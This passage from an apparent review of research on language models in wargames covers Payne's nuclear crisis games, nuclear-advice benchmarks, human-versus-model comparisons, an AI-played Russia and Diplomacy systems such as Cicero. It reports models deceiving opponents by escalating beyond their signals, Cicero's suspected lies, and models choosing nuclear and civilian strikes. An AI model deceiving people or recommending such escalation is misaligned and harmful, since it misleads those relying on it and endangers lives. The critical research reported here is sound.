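The win counts leave out games that models played against themselves. Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. The two changes overlap because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three of their deadline games. Against Gemini, Claude's record fell only from 3–0 to 2–1. Most of Claude's decline therefore came from a change in how GPT-5.2 played.

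Twelve games per model are too few for a firm ranking. Claude won 8 of its 12, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 39% to 86%, which includes the 50% expected of a player no better than its rivals. The reversals are uncertain too. If deadlines made no difference and Claude's eight wins fell at random among its twelve games, the two groups of six would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 is also about 6%.

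GPT-5.2's behaviour is better evidence of a deadline effect than its wins are. It chose or reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, 450 or above, in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. Chance would produce a difference this large well under 1% of the time. But the deadline may not be the whole cause, because Payne wrote deadlines into particular stories. In the "first strike" scenario, the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and in the "regime survival" scenario, defeat would destroy the government. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and shifts in power between the two states. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Playing the same story with and without a time limit would separate them.

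### Forecasts, signals and accidents

Payne scored each forecast by the gap, in ladder points, between the action a model predicted and the one its opponent took. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because every conventional option on the ladder lies between 3 and 100. A model that predicted a formal protest (3) when its opponent launched an armed border incursion (50) would count as accurate, though the difference could matter greatly to a government.

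The largest errors came at the most critical moments. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude had almost enough territory to win outright on turn 11. Because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, Claude judged that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking" and forecast that it would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. Merrill, Lee and Karger saw a similar weakness in long-range forecasts, where capable models projected a trend past the point where it broke.

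Payne describes the gaps between signals and actions as deception, and Claude's behavior supports this description. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Its written reasons make the intention fairly explicit. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, quotes Claude explaining that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation", where the miscalculation is its opponent's expectation of restraint.

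The paper is less clear about how a signal could deceive anyone about the move it accompanied. According to one appendix, a player saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, but another passage treats signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the appendix is right, a false signal could only give the player a misleading reputation.

The paper's most dramatic example has a related problem. Payne presents GPT-5.2's strike on turn 19 as taking advantage of the reputation it had built over a long game by announcing more than it did. But on that turn GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725) and chose exactly that, and an accident raised the action to 1000.

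Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none did so plainly. Their opponents then tended to treat the accidents as deliberate aggression. A leader who wanted to prevent a war would have had good reason to explain, though the other side might not have believed the explanation.

### What the 95% figure counts

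Commentators often cite 95% as the share of Payne's games that involved nuclear weapons, but they use the number for different things. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), an essay by a nuclear policy researcher and a wargaming expert, gives it both as the share of games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling and as the share with tactical use. In Payne's paper, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did in 20 (95%). At least one side took an action at 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games.

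That second 95% overstates how often a model decided to use a nuclear weapon. The range above 450 includes two options, at 850 and 950, that are only threats to destroy cities. Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were separate games in which nobody used one later, nuclear weapons exploded in 17 games, or 81%. The counts also seem to use the level of an action after any accident, so some of those explosions may have been accidental. Nuclear use was still common. The only game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going past nuclear signalling.

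Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one case and 950 in the other, and the software raised both to 1000. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, which could mislead someone who reads only the examples. Gemini launched the only deliberate attack, on turn 4 of a first-strike scenario.

Nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of actions at 450 or above according to the paper's text, but after 14% (4 of 28 turns) according to a table. Payne's summary gives 25%, which in the paper is the figure for all nuclear-level actions, including mere signalling. These discrepancies do not change the conclusion, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage from the study.

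No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of actions. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. Territory went to whichever side took the action higher on the escalation ladder, so a concession almost always lost ground, and nothing in the score rewarded peace. The ladder also had no option for a private exchange like the one that helped end the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

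### The same model in other tests

GPT-5.2 has also answered nuclear questions in two studies with very different designs, and its advice looks different in each. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models to recommend one option from a short list, with no opponent and no later turns. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

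Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of a scripted conflict. Their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy had none and could not retaliate, and the prompt said the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in every one of its 90 English runs, including those where its side was already far ahead. But it never deliberately chose strategic nuclear war in Payne's game.

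Part of the gap between the benchmark and Payne's game arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47% of games. That is well short of Payne's figure, but it shows how a model that seems safe when asked single questions could be dangerous over a long crisis.

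The benchmark also shows how unreliable a single answer is. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

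### The dispute over why models escalate

Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how wars start than about how to prevent them. Panda and Reddie develop this idea, arguing that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the bravado without the doubts. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it.

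Touchent's results lend it some indirect support. In the version in which launching was least necessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Its reasoning used moral language, such as references to loss of life, in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English runs, although the prompt contained no such words. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more concerned with the victims. But he could not inspect the training data, and five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs in every language. The launch rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When he added an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English, the rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

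League and Dawson propose instead that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, not from the model's disposition. In the first version of their wargame, the two AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely, without a menu. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

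They concede that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question, and that their set-up differed from Payne's in both goals and moves. If each peaceful version had three runs, none with nuclear use, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 56%. That would be enough to doubt that Payne's 95% applies to their game, but it would not show which difference was responsible.

Payne's game fits their account fairly well. He did not write an explicit goal into the code, but in the scenario about scarce minerals he told both sides that whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything. The models could see after each turn how territory had moved, so they could learn that harsher actions gained more of it. GPT-5.2 explained its nuclear strike on the last turn of that scenario by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", which was true under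 the rules.

Objectives cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude and GPT-5.2 made very different choices in the same open-ended scenarios. Payne also sees his three models' temperaments in older models from the same companies, which played in prisoner's dilemma tournaments he ran earlier with Baptiste Alloui-Cros.

Payne suspects a third influence, the later training in which people rate a model's answers. He thinks it made GPT-5.2 strongly favour restraint until defeat was certain. Panda and Reddie attribute almost the opposite view to him, that this training makes models favour escalation. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base in 2024 fits Payne's view better. It had not had this training and was by far the most likely to launch, though it was also worse at following instructions of any kind.

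These explanations are compatible. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by running the same crisis with and without an order to win, with a menu of moves and with free moves, and with several models in each condition. If nuclear use occurred in 90% of games under one condition and 60% under another, about 29 games of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few hundred simulated crises are feasible, unlike the 784 campaigns needed for the election trial described in the previous section.

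Panda and Reddie object more broadly that calling these exercises wargames is a "category error". They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that models playing one another supply data only about models. That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what presidents would do. The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to take a model's advice, who needs to know how the model behaves.

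### Winning, willingness and judgment

Payne's win rates measure skill at one game whose rules rewarded the harsher move, so they do not separate strategic skill from willingness to escalate. A model with no insight that always chose a harsher action than its opponent would gain territory every turn. GPT-5.2's six wins under deadlines may reflect better strategy or just more willingness to escalate. The win rates also do not show whether winning was worth the risk.

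Claude's game against itself shows how a winning move in the simulation could be a bad decision in a real crisis. One copy was losing badly, then threatened to destroy the other's cities while its opponent made a smaller nuclear threat, and this jump won the game by turn 7. But the threat was subject to the accident rule, under which the software could raise an action by one, two or three rungs. If each increase was equally likely, the threat had a 3% to 10% chance of turning into strategic nuclear war. The rules treated such a war as a disaster only if both sides chose it on the same turn, and they did not count deaths, which a cabinet would surely have considered before approving the plan. The two copies of GPT-5.2 that spent 40 turns in a near stalemate would rate poorly under Payne's scoring, but anyone living nearby would have been glad of the stalemate.

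Judgment is harder to measure, but the records contain some evidence of it. On turn 6 of Claude's game against itself, one copy wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened the other's cities in the same turn, so its sound analysis did not lead to caution. Consistency is a poor measure of judgment too. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

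The first-strike scenario gave the models a better chance to show judgment. In the prompt, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was preparing to attack, and only decisive nuclear action could save the country. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4. In a game against Gemini, Claude noticed that its general briefing rated intelligence on the opponent as only moderately reliable, with significant gaps. It reasoned that acting on a false alarm could start the war it feared. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won.

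## Wargames that set models beside human experts

Claude's caution in the first-strike scenario looks sensible, but Payne had no record of what an experienced general or diplomat would have done with the same briefing. Other researchers have compared people and models, either by giving them the same crisis or by having them play against each other. The results matter to armed forces because a model that behaves like a foreign government would be a cheap opponent to train against.

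### The same crisis for people and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is an early comparison of models with human experts. More than 100 national-security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation then made the same decisions in the teams' place. Sometimes the model chose directly, and sometimes it first wrote out a discussion among the players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on individual actions. The models' choices also changed with the instructions and with whether the model wrote a discussion first.

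The models were worst at imitating particular people. Descriptions of the players' backgrounds made no difference to the models' choices, even when the players were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Lamparth and colleagues called the discussions the models wrote farcical because the players were so harmonious. They expected more capable models to write better discussions, but advised decision-makers to be cautious about replacing human recommendations with a model's. They left open whether people or models would make fewer errors.

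*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. It used four exercises that instructors had written to train graduate students in the United States. Three were about disputes between states, in the Middle East, over Taiwan and trade, and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one actor, such as Qatar, Russia or the Red Cross, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. The researchers gave six models the same reading and options and counted how often each model picked exactly what the students had picked.

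| Model | Agreement with students, first round (63 decisions) | Agreement with students, second round (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

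Solopova and colleagues conclude that models revise their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but the difference could have simpler explanations in the study's design. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the researchers prompted each model to play both rounds in a single answer. A model that followed this prompt chose its second moves without learning how the first had turned out. It also decided for every government, so when it moved for China it could already know what it had chosen for the United States.

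The wildfire exercise also distorts the comparison, because it lasted only one round and models and students agreed on it more than on any other. A model that matched the students on 14 of the 18 wildfire decisions and 20 of the other 45 would score 54% in the first round, like Gemini, but only 44% on the three exercises that continued. Some of its apparent decline would come from dropping the wildfire exercise.

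The human baseline is also weak. The players were students, although the paper refers at one point to "expert judgment". The number of decisions implies that only one group played each actor, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. And 63 decisions are too few to rank the leading models. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 54% runs from about 42% to 66%, which includes the scores of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT.

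Students and models both chose harsher actions in the second round. Mistral's increase was the largest and Qwen's the smallest on the instructors' six-level severity scale. The models-only games in the previous section also escalated over time, but people escalated here too, which suggests that the story or the available options caused at least some of the rise.

The models' reasons are harder to interpret. GPT-4o sorted each model's justifications into eleven categories. Strategic stability and de-escalation was the most common, at 34% to 38%, and economic reasoning made up another 17% to 21%. Solopova and colleagues conclude that all six models favour cooperation and rarely reason like adversaries. However, GPT-4o's instructions defined the stability category to include deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power, so a threat meant to deter an enemy would count as evidence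 of a preference for de-escalation. The researchers' own grouping also places the category under strategic rather than cooperative reasoning. They did not analyse the students' reasons, so the study cannot show whether models justify their choices differently from people. In the economic decisions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and interference with supply chains, while the students, ChatGPT and Gemini preferred to coordinate with allies.

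### Officers against an AI Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored under naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone, near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. In each of the five turns, the officers had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision, and the model produced a single decision for the whole Russian state. A human gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

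The institute built a lot of scaffolding around the model. Its prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest for Putin's regime. It also set a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could change during the game. For example, if NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1.

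The model was good at applying several kinds of pressure at once. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also began deniable undersea operations. Some officers wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The model also invented a plausible-sounding legal basis for the Russian presence, and the officers had to debate how to answer it. The officers and four outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of ambiguity and deniable pressure realistic.

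But the specialists also found this Russia too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin telephone another leader to intimidate him, and never overreacted. They said the real Kremlin is more volatile and takes risks to avoid humiliation. Wolfe traces much of the problem to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament. The Russian state also ran too smoothly, with no broken equipment and no officers hiding bad news from their superiors.

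Some of the model's moves lacked a purpose, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment. Others rested on factual errors. The model cited the SOLAS convention on safety at sea as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for one. It also offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. ChatGPT 4.0 is several versions older than GPT-5.2, which Payne tested, so newer models might make fewer such mistakes.

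The reviews conflict on whether the model responded to NATO's moves. Wolfe credits it with adjusting its pressure to them, but also reports complaints that it escalated at the same pace whatever NATO did. The second view fits the prompt better, since Wolfe found that changes of 0.1 in the weights made little difference to the model's behaviour.

Nobody in the exercise could check whether Russia would have made these moves, and Wolfe acknowledges that validating such behaviour is difficult. The reviewers judged whether the moves were plausible, knowing that a machine had made them, and no human team played Russia for comparison. A blind test would be more informative. Researchers could show specialists pairs of moves, one by a model and one by an experienced human player, and ask which was the machine's. Specialists who were guessing would be right half the time. If they could identify the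 machine's move 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting that ability. That is roughly eleven pairs for each of the nineteen reviewers in this exercise.

### Scenario sets without an answer key

Senior officers are seldom free for repeated games, so some researchers have specialists write many short dilemmas and then record which option each model prefers. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a benchmark of this kind that tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to Russia and China than to the United States and Britain.

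The benchmark does not mark any option as correct, so its results describe only the models' leanings. An official who thinks the West has been too timid and one who thinks it has been too aggressive could choose opposite models based on the same results.

Some of the same researchers later wrote the nuclear benchmark described in the previous section. In it, Jensen and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of models by suitability for nuclear decisions, partly because military users might pick whichever model complies or chooses force most often. They do treat it as a deficiency when a model's answers change from run to run, or with the framing of a question or the order of the options. This distinction is sound, because an adviser whose recommendation depends on which option comes first is unreliable, whichever option is best.

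International law provides another partial standard. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 command states in 90 simulated crises across three regions, with no human players. The main test was the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. All three models broke it, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average simulated civilian casualty figure for the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

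Drinkall does not claim to identify the best decisions, but a legal test can identify some wrong ones. A model that regularly chose civilian targets would be a dangerous adviser however good its strategy, though a model that never attacked them might still lose a war through poor strategy.

### What agreement with experts can prove

When researchers do have experts' choices, they often report how frequently a model made the same ones. That number is difficult to interpret unless they also report how often the experts agreed with one another. Suppose 100 expert teams face the same crisis over a seized ship, and 50 choose sanctions, 30 choose a naval escort and 20 choose private talks. The chance that two teams picked at random made the same choice is:

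0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A model that always chooses sanctions will match 50% of the teams, while one that varies its choices just as the experts do will match only 38%. The first model scores higher even though it behaves less like the experts and would never propose talks. This affects how to read the results of Solopova and colleagues' study, which used a single group's choice as the answer to each question. Gemini's 54% could be about what a second group of students would have scored, or well below it.

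Lamparth and colleagues had many teams, so they could compare the spread of choices as well as the most common one. The spread matters more to anyone who wants models to stand in for people, because leaders often surprise their opponents by doing something unusual. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how weird people are. Her doubt fits the findings that the simulated players' personalities made no difference and that the simulated Russia never reacted with anger.

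Agreement between models and experts is also weak evidence that a choice was wise. Political experts are often mistaken, and models are trained on many of their books and articles. If experts and a model both recommend sanctions, the model may be reproducing the experts' view.

The value of agreement with human experts therefore depends on the model's job. A model that plays a typical allied government in a training exercise should choose what such governments usually choose, so similarity to experienced officials is a reasonable goal. A model that advises a prime minister is most valuable when it is right and her other advisers are wrong, which a similarity score cannot measure. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a review of research in this field, found 413 papers that combined a relevant subject with an evaluation, benchmark, dataset or similar tool, but warned against treating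 them all as direct evidence about statecraft.

### Whether models belong in wargames

Defenders of AI in wargames argue that games played by people are expensive and infrequent. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that they also tend towards worst-case scenarios, because the starting scenario limits what can follow. If a game begins with China fully mobilised and committed to war and American forces out of position, China will always win and the players will learn little. Cheaper AI games would let planners try many starting scenarios.

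League and Dawson add that AI systems will probably inform national security decisions at all levels, so wargames should include them to show how those decisions hold up under stress. They want researchers to calibrate the AI players and run games as controlled experiments, with enough games to measure the effect of chance. Most of the human wargames they have reviewed that are labeled analytic also do not meet that standard.

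Some armed forces are already bringing AI into planning and wargaming. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project to draft operations plans and automatically wargame possible courses of action for the military commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), in autumn 2026 the US Army reported testing AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, and NATO staff used an AI system to help write exercise material.

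Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, two AI researchers, oppose letting such games influence decisions yet. In 2025 they and their colleagues reviewed 100 studies for *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* and argued that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. Their newer paper, *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026), is about safety. It argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The concern is greatest in open-ended games, where a model's words can determine both what a player tries to do and what then happens. Matlin and Riedl name five ways such games can go wrong, and the exercises above help to illustrate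 them:

- Decision laundering is roughly what happens when a human choice comes out of the game looking like a neutral finding. The AI Russia stayed below open war partly because the prompt penalised escalation. A briefing that said "the wargame shows Russia would hold back" would present the designers' assumption as a discovery.
- Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. Players can ask a human umpire why their blockade failed, and other officers can dispute the answer. A model can supply an explanation too, but it may not be the real reason for the ruling.
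- In role collapse, a model slips out of the character it is supposed to play and falls back on its own habits. The pacifists and sociopaths who all made the same choices are an example.
- Escalation-through-adjudication occurs when the umpire makes the crisis worse even though the players are restrained. If one side sends a patrol boat and the model narrates a collision with casualties, the next move will probably be harsher.
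- A failure of strategic imagination leaves everyone in the game with conventional options. The AI Russia never tried a direct call between heads of state, which the specialists considered typical of the real one.

Matlin and Riedl think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that might influence decisions, and League and Dawson want much the same tests. The two pairs disagree about what a successful test would allow. League and Dawson hope that calibrated players and large, controlled runs will produce findings planners can rely on. Matlin and Riedl say wargames can expose failures but do not amount to a safety case, and they do not think ordinary benchmarks can establish safety in these settings either.

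There are reasons to hold models to a stricter standard than human wargames, which influence policy without any audited safety case even though their scenarios can be skewed and their samples tiny. One model may play every side and also umpire, so a single bias can affect the whole game. Running the game a thousand times would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias, and a minister may then trust the wrong answer more than the opinions of twelve officers. Early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models also produced play that looked more "rational" but used nuclear weapons more often.

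The demand for a safety case is most convincing when a model umpires a game or is meant to represent a particular foreign leader, because the officers who use the results have little way of checking the rulings or the portrayal. It is less convincing when a model only suggests moves that a planning team may have overlooked, because the team can judge each suggestion and a bad one takes only a few minutes to reject.

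A safety case would also have to cover what happens to the material after the game. Eurasia Review describes a chain in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third proposes an urgent response after the label marking the strike as an exercise has been lost. The officer at the end sees three reports that agree, all based on one invented event. This chain is hypothetical, but in November 1979 a recorded attack scenario reached American commands outside the air defence headquarters, and fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes.

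## The board game Diplomacy

The specialists who reviewed ChatGPT's play as Russia could judge only whether its moves were plausible, because the exercise had no winner. The board game Diplomacy does have a winner, and because it also depends on private bargaining, AI researchers have long used it to study systems that must talk and plan at the same time.

### How the game works

Diplomacy is set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players run Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the number it holds at the end of a game year determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who holds 18 wins. If nobody does, the survivors can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a time limit and is scored by the centres each player holds.

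Diplomacy is played without dice, and each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each turn, players first negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. Then all seven write secret orders for their units and reveal them together.

All units are equally strong, so an army usually needs help to push out another. Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich. It fails alone, but if an Italian army in Tyrolia supports it, the attack is two against one and Germany loses the city. France therefore has to persuade Italy, but Italy may agree and then do nothing, warn Germany, or send another army into Marseilles while the French are busy. France finds out only when the orders are revealed. Since only one player can win outright, the members of every alliance eventually have a reason to break it.

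Some people play a version without messages, called "gunboat" or "no-press" Diplomacy. Researchers can estimate how much the talking matters by comparing this version with the standard game.

### Cicero

In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game, including negotiation, at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planning engine with a dialogue model, a small language model trained further on messages from about 40,000 online games. The planning engine predicted what every other player would do, then chose Cicero's orders and the orders it would try to get its conversation partner to give. The dialogue model wrote a message to fit that plan, and filters discarded messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away to an enemy. Cicero recomputed its plan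 after each message it sent or received.

To predict people, the planning engine assumed that each player would look for a strategy with a high value of:

U = u − λ × D

Here u is how much the strategy benefits the player, D is how far it departs from what people typically do after the same conversation, and λ is the weight on D. The larger λ is, the more Cicero expects a person to act as others have after similar conversations, and the more a promise affects its prediction. When λ is small, it expects the person to do whatever benefits them most. Cicero needs the second term because a program that learns only by playing against itself can settle on habits that no human ally would understand.

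One of the paper's examples shows the effect of both terms. Cicero plays France, and England offers to leave the English Channel if France moves its armies off the coast. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed if England were lying.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the others. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. However, each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which left people little time for elaborate schemes. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered how messages related to the current turn's orders, but not how they might affect a relationship later in the game.

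### Tactics or talk

Press reports credited Cicero with negotiation and trickery, but winning the game does not prove skill at either. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. The copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good, and would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people in all seven roles. As Austria it averaged 7.9 centres, against 1.0 for people. As Italy, which requires more careful coordination, it averaged 4.1 against 3.9.

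To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the talks and compared them with the final ones. They counted a suggestion as successful if the other player adopted it and had not already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

Part of this gap may come from distrust. Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players that a computer was in the game, and by the end most could identify it fairly reliably. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, according to the researchers' software. That comparison is rough, because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. People also lied to Cicero more, in about 5% of the messages they sent it,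 compared with 2% of those they sent one another. Someone who suspects that an ally is a machine has a reason to ignore its advice, even if its arguments are good. The study therefore shows that Cicero persuaded people less when they knew a machine was playing, which is the more likely situation for a government using AI openly.

A second experiment had no human players. In each of 180 games between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The researchers varied whether the messages were normal, limited to content about moves, or picked at random from old games. The most effective type of message gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France rather than Russia gained 2.8. The result shows that Cicero could play well without talk, but talk might still help with people, because the copies seldom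 changed their plans at one another's suggestion.

The record of Diplodocus, another Meta system, built for the version of the game without messages, also suggests that tactics can contribute a lot to success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports expert players' accounts of both systems. When Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, it first built up a navy, and one account credits it with raising the limit of skill in that version of the game. The paper also reports that Cicero found ways to exploit features of the negotiation phase, so its success with people was probably not purely tactical.

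### Changing the goal and the training

Mukobi, who also worked on the eight-country escalation study, had earlier helped to change the rules of Diplomacy so that players could benefit from peace. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), players earn a point each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of military units. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A power with six centres and two units earns four points a year, but its neighbours may notice that it is poorly defended.

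Models of the GPT-4 generation mostly disarmed together, and GPT-4 collected the most points for the group. The contrast with Payne's nuclear crisis game fits the view that a game's objective explains much of how aggressively models play it, though the two games also used different models.

The peace was fragile. The researchers programmed one player to cooperate until the others had disarmed, seize their centres using a program trained for conquest, and then disarm in time to collect points. One such player could profit. The models kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks began and failed to organise a joint defence. Each condition had only five games, but a government using a model as an adviser would want to know that it could be this trusting.

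In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) gave a general language model a memory, a step for guessing other players' intentions, and a planner that set intermediate goals. The system improved by playing against itself, without using records of human games. In games against Cicero, it won 6.7% of the time and Cicero won 6.1%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant.

Guan and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. GPT-4 with none of them won 0.4% of its games against Cicero. Inferring other players' intentions raised this to 0.7%, intermediate goals to 3.3%, a procedure for negotiating to 3.8%, memory to 5.2% and self-play to 6.7%. Planning towards intermediate goals brought the largest gain, while the negotiation procedure added only half a percentage point. Each gain may depend on the order in which the parts were added, but the result agrees with Wongkamjan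 and colleagues' finding about Cicero.

### Unmodified models

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use a general model without any of this machinery. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, which is software that runs the game around a model. It lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Each turn, the harness describes the board in words, including the nearest enemies and supply centres for every unit, and lists legal orders. It also keeps a private diary for the model and a rating of each relationship, from enemy to ally.

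In the main test, the model under study always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, ending in 1925 at the latest. The score was:

Score = years survived + supply centres held + years saved by an early win

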